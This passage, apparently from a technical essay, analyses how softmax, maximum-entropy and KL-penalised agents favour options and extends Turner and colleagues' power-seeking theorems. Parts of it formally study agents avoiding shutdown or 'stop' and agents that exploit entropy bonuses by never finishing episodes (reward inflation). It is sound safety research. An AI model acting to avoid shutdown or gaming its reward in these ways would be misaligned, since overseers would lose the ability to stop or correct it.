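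If a waiting state is added between "stop" and A, at least as many assignments favour continuing as favour stopping, at every discount factor and temperature. The swap used for optimal agents proves this too. The general theorem requires the swap to leave the whole list of plans unchanged, which it does not do here. The result still holds for a softmax because the odds between two plans do not depend on the other plans. This guarantee is weaker than the two-to-one guarantee, which is lost because swapping A with B in one assignment can give the same result as swapping A with C in another.

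Softmax choice also gives some probability to dominated plans, which optimal agents can ignore. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, the agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states or alternate between them. Alternating earns the average of the two rewards, so it is never strictly better than staying in the better state.

Suppose "stop" leads to such a pair of states, and "continue" leads to a choice of three absorbing states. If rewards are independent and identically distributed and there is no discounting, each of the five states is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent continues 60% of the time. At a very high temperature, an outcome softmax gives each long-run pattern the same probability. Each side has three patterns, so the agent continues only 50% of the time. The theorem does not cover this case, because nothing on the larger side is a copy of alternating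 between the pair. If the pair were on the larger side, the dominated plan would strengthen the tendency to favour that side. In the fork, for example, letting the agent alternate between B and C would raise the mean probability of continuing from 2/3 at low temperatures to 3/4 at high ones.

### Choosing one action at a time

An agent that draws from whole outcomes has to be quite competent because, however random the draw, it must then carry out the plan that leads to the outcome it drew. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random.

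An action softmax is closer to the steering wheel. At the start of the fork, it compares the utility of A with the better of B and C, and makes one draw between two actions. Let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 at x = 0. With no discounting and utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the probability of continuing is:

- σ(−5/α) if A has 10, since the better of B and C is then worth 5
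- σ(5/α) if A has 5
- σ(10/α) if A has 0.

The first two add up to 1, so the mean probability of continuing is

(1 + σ(10/α))/3.

This is 2/3 at very low temperatures and falls towards 1/2 as α grows. But the orbit count stays at 4/6 at every finite temperature, because the action with the higher optimal value is always more likely. So for any choice between two actions, an action softmax favours the same action as an optimal agent. In the orbit of 120 assignments that mostly favours stopping, it favours stopping in 70 at every temperature, whereas an outcome softmax favours stopping in none at high enough temperatures.

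The two rules respond differently to randomness because an action softmax depends only on the value of the best plan behind each action, not on how many good plans there are. If "continue" led to 1,000 outcomes, an agent using an action softmax at a very high temperature would still continue only half the time.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the same difference with three equally good routes between two places. One route separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two separate later. A softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of 1/3. A softmax over actions gives 50% to the route that separates first and 25% to each of the others, and these percentages can change for the return journey. The softmax over actions divides probability among the options at each junction, so a route loses probability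 at every junction along it. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the route with the highest reward may therefore not be the most probable.

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested both rules on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of more than 300,000 segments. Each model learned the drivers' preferences from some of the trips and then predicted the routes of 7,403 others. On average, the most likely route under the softmax over routes shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the softmax over actions. The softmax over routes also gave the drivers' actual routes a higher probability. The difference in shared distance is statistically significant but small, and taxi drivers plan whole routes as part of their job, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents that choose one step at a time.

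Some softmax agents also take their own later randomness into account. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, studied how people guess someone's goal from their movements. Turner and Tadepalli cite them for the softmax rule, but Baker and colleagues apply it to single actions, and each action's value assumes that the agent will go on choosing by the same noisy rule. In the fork, an agent of this kind knows that it may pick the worse of B and C at the halfway state, so continuing is worth less to it. The mean probabilities of continuing under the three rules are:

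| Temperature α | Softmax over outcomes | Softmax over actions, assuming perfect play later | Softmax over actions, allowing for later noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 54.1% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 50.0% |

An agent that expects to choose badly has less reason to keep its options open. A maximum-entropy agent also takes its future randomness into account, but it receives an entropy bonus for that randomness, which gives it a reason to keep more options open.

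Randomness at every step can make an agent more likely to die than to survive. Suppose a game offers four moves at each step and one of them is always fatal. At a very high temperature, an action softmax picks the fatal move a quarter of the time, so it has only a 5.6% chance of surviving ten moves. If four of five moves are fatal, it has only a 20% chance of surviving the first. The safe move becomes likelier than the four fatal ones together only when it is worth over α ln 4, or about 1.4α, more than each of them. Turner and Tadepalli make a related distinction between rules that designers can retarget over actions and rules that they can retarget over final outcomes. Here, the first kind tends to choose a fatal move, since most of the available actions are fatal. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind less worrying but also less useful.

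### Patience and the effective temperature

The temperature of an action softmax is only high or low relative to the differences between action values, and discounting changes those differences. Suppose A, B and C pay a reward at every step instead of once. Let a be the reward per step at A, h the reward at the halfway state, and m the better of the rewards at B and C. The value of continuing minus the value of stopping is

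[γ/(1 − γ)] × [(1 − γ)h + γm − a].

Dividing this by α and applying σ gives the probability of continuing:

P(continue) = σ([(1 − γ)h + γm − a]/τ), where τ = α(1 − γ)/γ.

Here τ is the effective temperature, measured against rewards per step. When γ is close to 1, τ is roughly α(1 − γ), or α divided by the agent's horizon. A patient agent adds up a small difference in reward over many steps, so it acts less randomly at the same α.

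For example, let a and h both be 0.5 and m be 0.6. At α = 1, the agent continues with a probability of 51% if γ = 0.5, 69% if γ = 0.9 and 99.99% if γ = 0.99. Most of this increase occurs because a more patient agent chooses the better reward more reliably. If the better reward were at A, a more patient agent would stop more reliably. Comparing these agents without adjusting the temperature might therefore make patience seem to create a strong preference for keeping options open.

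The behaviour of a very patient agent at a very high temperature depends on how the temperature α and the discount factor γ change together. Let A, B and C pay 10, 5 and 0 per step, in any order. If α is fixed and γ approaches 1, α(1 − γ) falls to 0 and the mean probability of continuing approaches 2/3. If γ is fixed and α grows without limit, the mean probability approaches 1/2. If both increase while α(1 − γ) stays at 10, it approaches (1 + σ(1))/3, or 57.7%. Other fixed values of α(1 − γ) give every result between 1/2 and 2/3.

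Patience has this effect only on choices with lasting consequences. Suppose the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and can move to a neighbouring state that gives 0. If it can come straight back, it loses only one step's reward by leaving, and the difference in value between staying and leaving is γ. At α = 1 and γ = 0.99, the agent leaves about 27% of the time, and raising γ further barely changes this. If the neighbouring state is absorbing, the difference is γ/(1 − γ), or 99, and the agent almost never leaves. A patient action softmax agent can therefore make many reversible moves to worse states and still reliably avoid being shut down, provided that shutdown is permanent and gives less reward per step than its alternatives.

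Rewards received only once do not have this effect either. If A, B and C each give a single reward when the agent arrives, the difference in value cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest rewards, however patient the agent is.

### POWER for an agent that makes mistakes

Turner and colleagues' version of POWER for limited agents uses the policy the agent would actually follow, so a softmax agent's POWER depends on the temperature.

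At infinite temperature, an action-softmax agent chooses actions uniformly at random, whatever the rewards are. Its return per step is a weighted average of the rewards of the states it visits, with weights that add up to 1 and don't depend on the rewards. If the rewards are drawn independently from one distribution, the expected value of this average is the distribution's mean. Every state, including shutdown, therefore has the same POWER, which is 1/2 if the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1.

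Between the two extremes, the POWER of the halfway state depends on the effective temperature. Let D be the difference between the rewards at B and C. The agent picks the better one with probability σ(D/τ). Picking at random would earn the average of the two rewards, and every extra bit of reliability earns a share of D, so the state's POWER is

1/2 + E[D × (σ(D/τ) − 1/2)].

With uniform rewards, the halfway state's POWER is 2/3 at τ = 0, about 0.65 at τ = 0.1 and 0.54 at τ = 1. Unlike for an optimal agent, discounting affects POWER in the fork for a softmax agent. At α = 9, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers τ from 1 to 0.09 and raises the halfway state's POWER from 0.54 to 0.66. The POWER of A remains 1/2 throughout, because the agent makes no decisions there.

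Optimal agents in the fork both favour the larger set of options and benefit from having it, but this version of POWER shows that a softmax agent can favour it without benefiting. At infinite temperature, an outcome softmax picks A, B or C with equal probability, so for this agent the halfway state has a POWER of 1/2, the same as A. The agent still continues two thirds of the time, although having more options doesn't help it earn reward. This behaviour comes entirely from the number of outcomes on the list, so the traditional argument that agents keep options open because options are useful can't explain it.

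### Duplicate outcomes and actions

The tendency depends partly on the number of outcomes, so the duplicates problem affects it. Suppose B and C are two names for the same outcome, and that one of the two real outcomes is worth 10 and the other 0. An optimal agent continues in one of the two assignments and stops in the other. An outcome softmax does almost the same at low temperatures, but its mean probability of continuing rises to 57% at α = 5 and 63% at α = 10, and approaches 2/3 as α goes to infinity. Above α = 10/ln 2, or about 14.4, it favours continuing in both assignments.

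The theorem does not apply here because it requires every way of shuffling the utilities to be possible, including those that give B and C different values. If all three outcomes are distinct, the mean probability of choosing B or C is 2/3 at every temperature. When B and C are the same outcome listed twice, the tendency to favour the larger set is absent at low temperatures and appears only as the agent becomes more random.

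In practice, options are often similar without being identical. *LESS is More* discusses a robot's model of a person who can walk round an obstacle on the left or the right. If the two paths are equally good, adding two more very close to the right-hand one cuts the left path's probability from a half to a quarter. The problem is worse for real movements, because paths vary continuously and there is no natural number of them, so the number in the model depends on how its designer samples them.

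The proposed remedy is to divide each path's softmax weight by a measure of how many paths are similar to it. Three identical paths then share the weight of one. In the fork with B and C as duplicates, this brings the mean probability of continuing back to 1/2 at every temperature. Two partly similar outcomes would together count as more than one outcome but less than two. The designer still has to decide which features make two paths similar.

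A small experiment with people supports the idea. The researchers recruited 80 participants online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and asked the rest to choose a path across a grid. In the group that saw one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. In the group that saw one on the left and three similar ones on the right, 41% did. Given the first group's choices, an ordinary softmax predicts that 23% of the second group would choose the left, while the corrected rule predicts 47.5%. The observed 41% differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. With only 37 people in the second group, the experiment can't rule out that adding similar paths has some effect, but people clearly did not treat them as three separate options.

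If an agent can go round in circles any number of times before reaching its goal, it has infinitely many possible plans. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum in the softmax formula may then be infinite, even if every state has a negative reward, and the formula no longer gives any probabilities. Discounting or a fixed time limit avoids this. The choice of list, like the choice of temperature, was part of their model of taxi drivers, which was restricted to a set of reasonably good routes. This restriction made the calculation faster and limited the number of circular routes.

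An action softmax is sensitive to the number of actions available, but not to the number of outcomes they lead to. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and the number of equivalent actions doesn't affect what an optimal agent should do. If the fork has two identical stop buttons, a very hot action softmax presses each of the three buttons a third of the time, so it stops with probability 2/3. With nine stop buttons, it stops 90% of the time, even if "continue" leads to a thousand different futures.

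## Why does an entropy bonus reward keeping futures open?

A maximum-entropy agent also draws each action from a softmax, but it includes the entropy of its later choices in each action's value. A state with two available actions can give it a bonus of up to α ln 2, while a state with only one action gives it no bonus. The agent therefore has a reason to go where it will have more choices, even if there is no reward there.

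### From the objective to the softmax rule

Suppose the agent makes a single choice among options with utilities u₁, u₂, and so on. It sets the probabilities p₁, p₂, … to maximise

Σ pᵢuᵢ + αH(p).

Let Z be the sum of exp(uᵢ/α) over all the options, and let qᵢ = exp(uᵢ/α)/Z be the softmax probabilities. Then uᵢ = α ln qᵢ + α ln Z, and substituting this into the objective gives

α ln Z − α KL(p, q),

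where KL(p, q) is the divergence of p from q. The first term doesn't depend on p. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so the softmax is the only best answer. The most the agent can achieve is α ln Z, which mathematicians call a log-sum-exp.

With utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and α = 5, the softmax gives an expected utility of 7.88 and an entropy bonus of 4.16, for a total of 12.04. Always taking the best option gives a utility of 10 and no bonus.

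For a longer problem, the agent needs a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the two halves of the soft version:

- Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]
- V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α), with the sum over the actions available in s.

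Here s′ is the next state, Q is the soft value of an action and V is the soft value of a state. The second line is the one-step solution with action values in place of utilities. The agent then chooses action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

The soft value of a state with n actions is at least the highest Q-value and at most α ln n above it. As α falls to 0, the soft value approaches the highest Q-value, and the equation becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for an optimal agent.

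Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy to whole routes in 2008. In his 2010 doctoral thesis, Ziebart used causal entropy, which measures the uncertainty in each action given only what has happened so far. Soft Q-learning (2017) used neural networks to learn soft action values, and soft actor-critic (2018) trained a policy alongside them. According to *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), researchers have also reached the maximum-entropy objective by treating control as probabilistic inference and by smoothing the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation.

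### With no rewards, the agent counts paths

If every reward is zero, the soft value of a state consists entirely of future entropy. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) builds a theory of behaviour on this case. It proposes that animals and artificial agents might act to keep a wide range of future paths available, using food and other rewards only as a means to keep moving. It also proves that the soft Bellman equation without rewards has exactly one solution for any γ between 0 and 1.

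In the fork, the agent has nothing left to decide at A, B or C, so all three have a soft value of 0. At the halfway state it chooses evenly between B and C, which is worth α ln 2. At the start, "stop" is worth 0 and "continue" is worth γα ln 2, so

P(continue) = exp(γ ln 2)/(1 + exp(γ ln 2)) = 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ).

This is 1/2 at γ = 0, about 0.59 at γ = 0.5 and 2/3 at γ = 1. The temperature cancels out because, without rewards, doubling α doubles every value the agent assigns.

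These figures are close to those for optimal agents with random rewards, which continue with probability 1/2 + γ/6. The two formulas agree at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and differ by less than half a percentage point in between. But they are this close only because the fork is so small. If the halfway state led to 1,000 outcomes instead of two, continuing at γ = 0.5 would be optimal for 75% of reward functions, while an agent seeking only entropy would continue 97% of the time.

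At γ = 1, the soft value at the start of the fork is α ln(1 + 2), or α ln 3, and the fork has three paths. The same holds in any deterministic, undiscounted world in which every path ends after finitely many steps. Let N(s) be exp(V(s)/α). With no rewards, the soft Bellman equation becomes

N(s) = sum of N(s′) over the available actions,

and N equals 1 where a path ends. This is the ordinary rule for counting paths. The soft value of a state is therefore α times the logarithm of the number of paths that start there, and the agent chooses each action in proportion to the number of paths that lie behind it.

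We can also see this by adding up the bonuses along a path. An agent that takes an action with probability p receives a bonus of −α ln p, so the bonuses over a whole path sum to −α times the logarithm of the path's probability. On average, this sum is α times the entropy of the agent's distribution over paths. For N paths, the maximum entropy is ln N, which the agent reaches by making them all equally likely. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the logarithm is the only smooth measure that assigns larger values to rarer steps and adds up along a path.

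Discounting shrinks these counts. If the next state's soft value equals that of N paths, the agent gives that state a weight of N^γ. At γ = 0.5, a state worth 100 paths has the same weight as 10 immediate endings.

Path counting makes a large difference in the game from the previous section, where one of four moves is fatal at every step. An action softmax at a very high temperature survives ten moves only 5.6% of the time. The game has 88,573 possible paths over ten moves, counting each death as the end of a path, and 59,049 of them avoid death. An undiscounted agent that seeks only entropy therefore survives two thirds of the time. It makes the fatal move on the first step about once in 88,573 games, because nearly all the paths begin with one of the other three moves. On the last step, it picks the fatal move a quarter of the time because no later choices remain.

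If four of the five moves are fatal, the same agent has a 90% chance of surviving the first move, compared with 20% for the very hot action softmax. But only one of the 41 paths survives all ten moves, so the agent still nearly always dies. In a finite game, an entropy bonus discourages early death without making survival to the end valuable in itself.

### What counts as a choice

The bonus depends on how many actions the modeller gives each state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give their agent a single action, to stay, in every absorbing state. Death then has a soft value of 0, and they conclude that the agent has an implicit survival instinct. Suppose instead that the agent in the fork could press either of two useless buttons once after reaching A. A would then be worth as much as the halfway state, and the agent would continue only half the time. If every state has the same number of actions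 for the same number of steps, the agent can collect the maximum bonus wherever it goes, so the bonus alone gives it no preference between states.

The entropy bonus counts each duplicate action separately. If the fork has nine stop buttons, then at γ = 1 nine of the agent's 11 paths involve pressing a stop button, so it presses one 82% of the time. Empowerment ignores such duplicates because it is based on the states an agent can bring about.

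The action-entropy bonus rewards only variety that the agent chooses. If a coin toss at the halfway state decided between B and C, the agent would have only one action there and would continue half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also study agents that receive a second bonus for the unpredictability of the next state. If the two bonuses have equal weight, the coin toss adds as much value as the choice did, and the probability of continuing returns to 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ).

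### Adding rewards

Rewards change the path count into a weighted sum. In a deterministic, undiscounted world with finite paths, the soft Bellman equation gives

exp(V(s)/α) = sum of exp(total reward/α) over all paths from s.

To find the probability of a path, one multiplies the probabilities of its actions. Each action's probability has the soft value of the next state on top and that of the present state underneath, both as exponentials, so all the intermediate ones cancel. The result is

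P(path) = exp(total reward/α) / sum of the same expression over all paths.

This is exactly an outcome softmax over paths. The agent still samples one action at a time, but its action values include the entropy of its later choices, which corrects for some routes passing through more junctions than others.

In the undiscounted fork, each outcome has one path, so everything proved for an outcome softmax also holds for a maximum-entropy agent. This includes the mean probability of 2/3 for continuing and Turner and Tadepalli's two-to-one guarantee. At high temperature, an outcome softmax tends to continue because more of the outcomes it samples from require continuing. A maximum-entropy agent behaves identically because its objective assigns value to having those extra outcomes available.

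The match requires all three conditions. If several paths lead to the same outcome, a maximum-entropy agent counts each path. If γ is below 1, the agent discounts the entropy at the halfway state, so at high temperatures its mean probability of continuing approaches 2^γ/(1 + 2^γ) instead of 2/3.

The match also fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the agent can take a safe 5 or a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both are worth 5 on average, so a maximum-entropy agent picks each half the time. Weighting each path by its chance of occurring times exp(reward/α) would instead give the gamble 98.7% of the probability at α = 1, because the winning path has such a high reward. But the agent can't control whether the gamble pays off. Causal entropy avoids this mistake by counting only the randomness in the agent's own actions.

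### An agent that does not yet know its tastes

The log-sum-exp also appears in a model with no entropy bonus. Suppose that just before each choice, every option's utility uᵢ receives a random shock αgᵢ, and the agent sees the shocks and takes the option with the highest total. The gᵢ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extreme values, shifted so that its average is 0. The probability that gᵢ is at most x is exp(−exp(−x − c)), where c is Euler's constant, about 0.577.

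The best option's payoff is at most x only if every option's payoff is. Multiplying the separate probabilities adds up their inner exponentials, which gives

P(best payoff ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − α ln Z)/α − c)).

This is the same Gumbel curve, shifted by α ln Z. The expected payoff of the best option is therefore α ln Z, which is the soft value. The probability that option i is the best is its softmax probability, as Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) recall in the proofs of *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*.

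*A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks* (Mai and Jaillet, 2020) shows that the two models remain equivalent over whole decision processes, including ones that never end. Economists have used the version with shocks since the 1980s to describe people whose reasons an observer can only partly see. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) includes the converse result that if an agent maximises rewards containing independent, identically distributed noise and its choices follow a softmax, the noise must have a Gumbel distribution, under standard assumptions about how the noise enters the rewards.

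A maximum-entropy agent therefore values its options like an optimal agent that expects to learn its tastes only when it makes each choice. A higher temperature corresponds to expecting those tastes to vary more. With no known rewards, the halfway state in the fork is worth α ln 2, or about 0.69α, because the better of two unknown taste shocks is positive on average. A is worth 0 because it offers only one action.

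Similarly, the halfway state has higher POWER than A because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one. The size of the advantage depends on the distribution. With uniform rewards, a choice among n absorbing states has a POWER of n/(n + 1), which never exceeds 1. The best of n Gumbel shocks averages α ln n, which grows without limit. With enough options, an entropy bonus can therefore outweigh any fixed reward, whereas under uniform rewards an extra option adds almost nothing to POWER once there are many.

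The main difference is that POWER assumes the agent's reward function never changes, while the Gumbel model draws new shocks at every step. Suppose one room allows a single permanent choice between B and C, and another lets the agent choose again at each of ten steps. An agent with a fixed reward function would pick the better option and stay with it, so it gains nothing from being able to switch. Without discounting, an entropy bonus makes the second room worth ten times as much as the first.

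Another difference is that the shocks are attached to actions, not to states like Turner and colleagues' rewards. Adding a second button that leads to B therefore raises the soft value of the halfway state from α ln 2 to α ln 3 without changing its POWER.

The agents also differ in what they know at the start. Turner and colleagues' optimal agents already know their reward functions, so with no discounting, the third that prefer A stop. An agent that had not yet learned its reward function, and whose first choice was not affected by a shock, would always continue, because the better of two unknown rewards is higher on average than a single one. A maximum-entropy agent continues only two thirds of the time because the Gumbel model also adds a shock to "stop" and to "continue".

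Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, object to applying these shocks to actions that have no immediate consequences. They compare such shocks with shocks to consumption, which affect only what the agent receives at that moment. If two menus for the next period are identical except that one has an extra option, an agent with shocks to consumption never picks the smaller menu unless the two are tied. An agent with independent shocks on every action sometimes commits to the smaller menu, though less than half the time. Frick and colleagues regard this as a defect in a model of rational choice. The same behavior appears in the fork, where an undiscounted agent with no rewards chooses to stop a third of the time.

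### A KL penalty treats options differently

Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the soft value for a KL-regularised agent. With π₀ as the reference policy and finitely many actions, it is

V(s) = α ln Σ π₀(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/α).

The only change is that each exponential is now weighted by its action's reference probability. These weights add up to 1 however many actions there are, so the formula takes a weighted average of the exponentials instead of the sum used with the entropy bonus.

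If all rewards are zero, the agent can do no better than copy the reference policy, which incurs no penalty. Every state then has a soft value of 0. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use this argument to show that the preference for states with more actions vanishes, so even an absorbing state is as good as any other. With a uniform reference policy, the agent in the fork continues half the time at every discount factor. If the reference policy continues 90% of the time, so does the agent, but only because it copies that policy, and it would do the same if the halfway state led only to B.

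When there are rewards, options can still help the agent obtain them. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and the halfway state offers utilities of 10 and 0. Its soft value is 9.3 at α = 1, 7.2 at α = 5, 5.6 at α = 20 and 5.1 at α = 100. As the temperature rises, the penalty for departing from the reference policy grows, so the agent goes from nearly always taking the 10 to choosing almost evenly, which is worth about 5 on average.

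The mean probability of continuing in the undiscounted fork, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, shows the effect on behaviour:

| Temperature α | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, uniform reference | Action softmax, assuming perfect play later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 54.8% | 62.7% |
| 20 | 66.7% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| 100 | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.8% |

The KL penalty lowers the probability more than an action softmax does because the agent's earlier choice accounts for the fact that its later choice will be imperfect and that even a partial improvement on the reference policy will be penalized.

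The result depends on the reference policy. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023) point out in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* that a KL penalty is the same as an entropy bonus with α ln π₀(a|s) added to the reward for each action. In the fork, a uniform reference policy subtracts α ln 2 from the reward at every junction. The path to A has one junction and the paths to B and C have two each, so the subtractions cancel the advantage of having more paths. If the reference policy continues two thirds of the time and then picks B or C with equal probability, every path has a reference probability of 1/3 and loses the same total reward. The KL-regularised agent then behaves exactly like the undiscounted maximum-entropy agent.

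Another way to restore the preference for options is to have the reference policy spread its probability over the same set of actions in every state, including actions that are impossible there. The agent is then penalized in absorbing states because it can't match the reference policy without the missing actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mention this version but find it hard to justify.

### Separating randomness from a liking for choice

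An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy both produce a softmax in a single choice, so we cannot tell from that choice whether an agent likes having more options. Fudenberg and Strzalecki separate softmax choice from the liking for more options by adding a parameter κ for choice aversion. Their agent has Gumbel shocks on its actions, but subtracts κ ln n from the value of any later menu with n options. They fix the scale of the shocks at α = 1; at other temperatures, the agent subtracts κα ln n.

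At κ = 0, this is the ordinary entropy bonus. At κ = 1, the deduction turns the bonus into a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Fudenberg and Strzalecki interpret this penalty as the effort of attending to the options, which an agent needs to favour the better ones but not to choose uniformly at random. Values of κ between 0 and 1 mix the bonus and the penalty.

One of their examples has the same structure as the fork. A school leaver can start work, which leads to one particular job, or go to college, which leads to a choice between two. If all the jobs are equally good and so are the two ways of spending the first period, the probability of going to college is

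2^(γ(1 − κ)) / (1 + 2^(γ(1 − κ))).

With γ = 1, this is 2/3 at κ = 0, 1/2 at κ = 1 and 1/3 at κ = 2. The agent with κ = 2 is as random in any single choice as the agent with κ = 0, but it tends to avoid the larger menu.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki also show that an agent with a menu of n options prefers to add another only if it would choose the new option with a probability above 1 − (n/(n + 1))^κ. At κ = 0 this threshold is 0, so the agent prefers to add any option, however bad, because a shock could always make it the best. Economists call this a preference for flexibility. At κ = 1, the agent wants a new option only if it would choose that option more often than a uniform draw would. For example, an agent with one option wants a second only if the second is better.

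Another example is a magazine subscription, which saves the reader from deciding whether to buy each issue. If subscribing doesn't lower the price per issue, a reader who would skip 30% of the issues is more likely than not to subscribe only if κ is above 0.51. Someone who likes making choices would rather decide every time.

Their main theorem lists conditions on observed choices that hold exactly when an agent fits this model, given a rich enough set of possible outcomes. Suppose the agent would face all the options of menus A and B together next period. With the ordinary entropy bonus (κ = 0), it prefers menu A now if it would then be more likely to pick an option from A than one from B. At κ = 1, it compares the average probability per option instead, so a menu gains nothing from size alone.

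The parameter κ also determines when an agent tends to decide. Frick and colleagues describe a student with offers from two PhD programmes, who can commit before or after the visit days and will attend both visits anyway. An agent with shocks only to consumption always waits, barring ties, because it may learn something. A discounted agent at κ = 0 is more likely to commit early. If the programmes are equally good and γ = 0.9, it does so 51.6% of the time, because the entropy bonus from choosing is worth more if it comes sooner. At κ = 1 or above, the agent tends to wait.

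Keeping options open can mean having a larger menu or delaying a commitment. A discounted entropy bonus favours larger menus but slightly discourages delay. In Fudenberg and Strzalecki's model, a single parameter, κ, controls both tendencies. Frick and colleagues note that any value of κ that makes the agent more likely to decide late also makes it more likely to choose smaller menus. Fudenberg and Strzalecki say they know of no evidence on how often people combine a preference for larger or smaller menus with a preference for earlier or later decisions.

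## How do temperature and discounting act together?

A maximum-entropy agent discounts later entropy bonuses and later rewards at the same rate, so a more patient agent values both more. Whether greater patience favors keeping options open depends on whether the reward for giving them up arrives at every step or only once.

### A reward at every step

Suppose "stop" leads to a room where the agent has one action and receives a reward of r at every step forever. "Continue" leads to a room with no reward, where the agent chooses among k actions at every step forever.

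The first room has a soft value of r/(1 − γ). In the second, the agent does best to choose evenly, which earns a bonus of α ln k at every step, so the room has a soft value of α ln k/(1 − γ). Both rooms are one step away, so the agent multiplies both values by γ. Dividing the difference by α and taking the exponential gives

odds of continuing = exp[γ(α ln k − r)/(α(1 − γ))].

The agent is more likely to continue than to stop when α is above r/ln k, and this threshold doesn't depend on γ. The temperature decides which side the agent favours, and the discount factor decides how firmly. With r = 1 and k = 4, the probability of continuing is:

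| Temperature α | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.3% | 35.1% | 0.4% |
| 1/ln 4, about 0.72 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 51.1% | 59.5% | 97.0% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 78.4% | over 99.99% |

Greater patience makes the agent more likely to stop at α = 0.5 and more likely to continue at α = 1.

With no reward for stopping, the temperature cancels out and the odds are k^(γ/(1 − γ)). For k = 2, they are 2 to 1 at γ = 0.5, 512 to 1 at γ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1 at γ = 0.99. In the original fork, the odds never exceed 2 to 1 because the agent has only one later choice.

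The second room contains no reward, so it has no value under either an action softmax or a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Under both rules, the odds of continuing are exp[−γr/(α(1 − γ))], so the agent is never more likely to continue than to stop, however high the temperature.

The threshold is independent of γ only because the rewards and the bonuses start at the same time. If the agent must first take n forced steps to reach the room with k actions, the threshold rises to r/(γⁿ ln k). With r = 1, k = 4 and n = 10, the threshold is 2.07 at γ = 0.9 and 0.80 at γ = 0.99.

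### A reward paid once

Now let "stop" pay a single sum R on arrival and nothing afterwards. The first room is then worth R at every discount factor, while the second is still worth α ln k/(1 − γ). The agent favours continuing when

1/(1 − γ) > R/(α ln k),

so the threshold now depends on the agent's horizon. With R = 100, α = 0.2 and k = 4, the bonus is only 0.28 per step, but a horizon of 361 steps is enough for it to outweigh the reward. This corresponds to a γ of about 0.997.

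The agent switches from almost certainly stopping to almost certainly continuing over a small range of γ. The odds of continuing are exp[γ(ln k/(1 − γ) − R/α)], which is about 1 in 10¹⁶ at γ = 0.997 and about 10²³ to 1 at γ = 0.9975. Between these values, the horizon grows only from 333 steps to 400.

The agent keeps its choices if α/(1 − γ) is above R/ln k and takes the reward if it is below. At any fixed temperature above 0, a patient enough agent therefore gives up any finite reward of this kind to keep its choices, while at any fixed γ below 1, an agent with a low enough temperature takes the reward. Knowing only that an agent is very patient and has a very low temperature isn't enough to predict what it does.

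Danger limits the horizon in the same way as discounting. If the second room ends with probability δ at each step, its soft value can't exceed α ln k/δ, however patient the agent is. In the example, a risk of more than about 1 in 361 per step makes stopping the better choice at every γ.

*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) shows the same conflict in trained agents and calls it reward inflation. The algorithm adds a bonus at every step of an episode but none afterward, which changes how much the agent gains by ending the episode. The paper's simplest task is a chain of five positions. The agent loses 0.05 at each step until it reaches the far end, which ends the episode. At α = 0.2, acting at random earns a bonus of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net reward of about 0.09 per step by never finishing.

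This is equivalent to the first example with r = 0.05 and k = 2, so the threshold temperature is roughly 0.07. In nine training runs with soft actor-critic at α = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the agent made hardly any progress. When the algorithm could lower α during training, the agent eventually learned to finish, though more slowly than agents trained without the bonus in their action values.

Yu and colleagues also changed the task so that the agent could stay at the far end and keep collecting bonuses. The agent then learned to go there easily. Every position now offered the same range of actions forever, so the bonus no longer favoured any position. However, they let α adjust in this test, so it isn't exactly comparable with the runs at a fixed α.

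A simulated two-legged robot behaved similarly. It could earn 300 by walking to a distant goal and lost 100 if it fell. Partway through training, it began doing the splits and staying in place, which avoided a fall and let it collect bonuses until the 1,600-step limit. It took a long time to abandon this behaviour, even after α had become very small.

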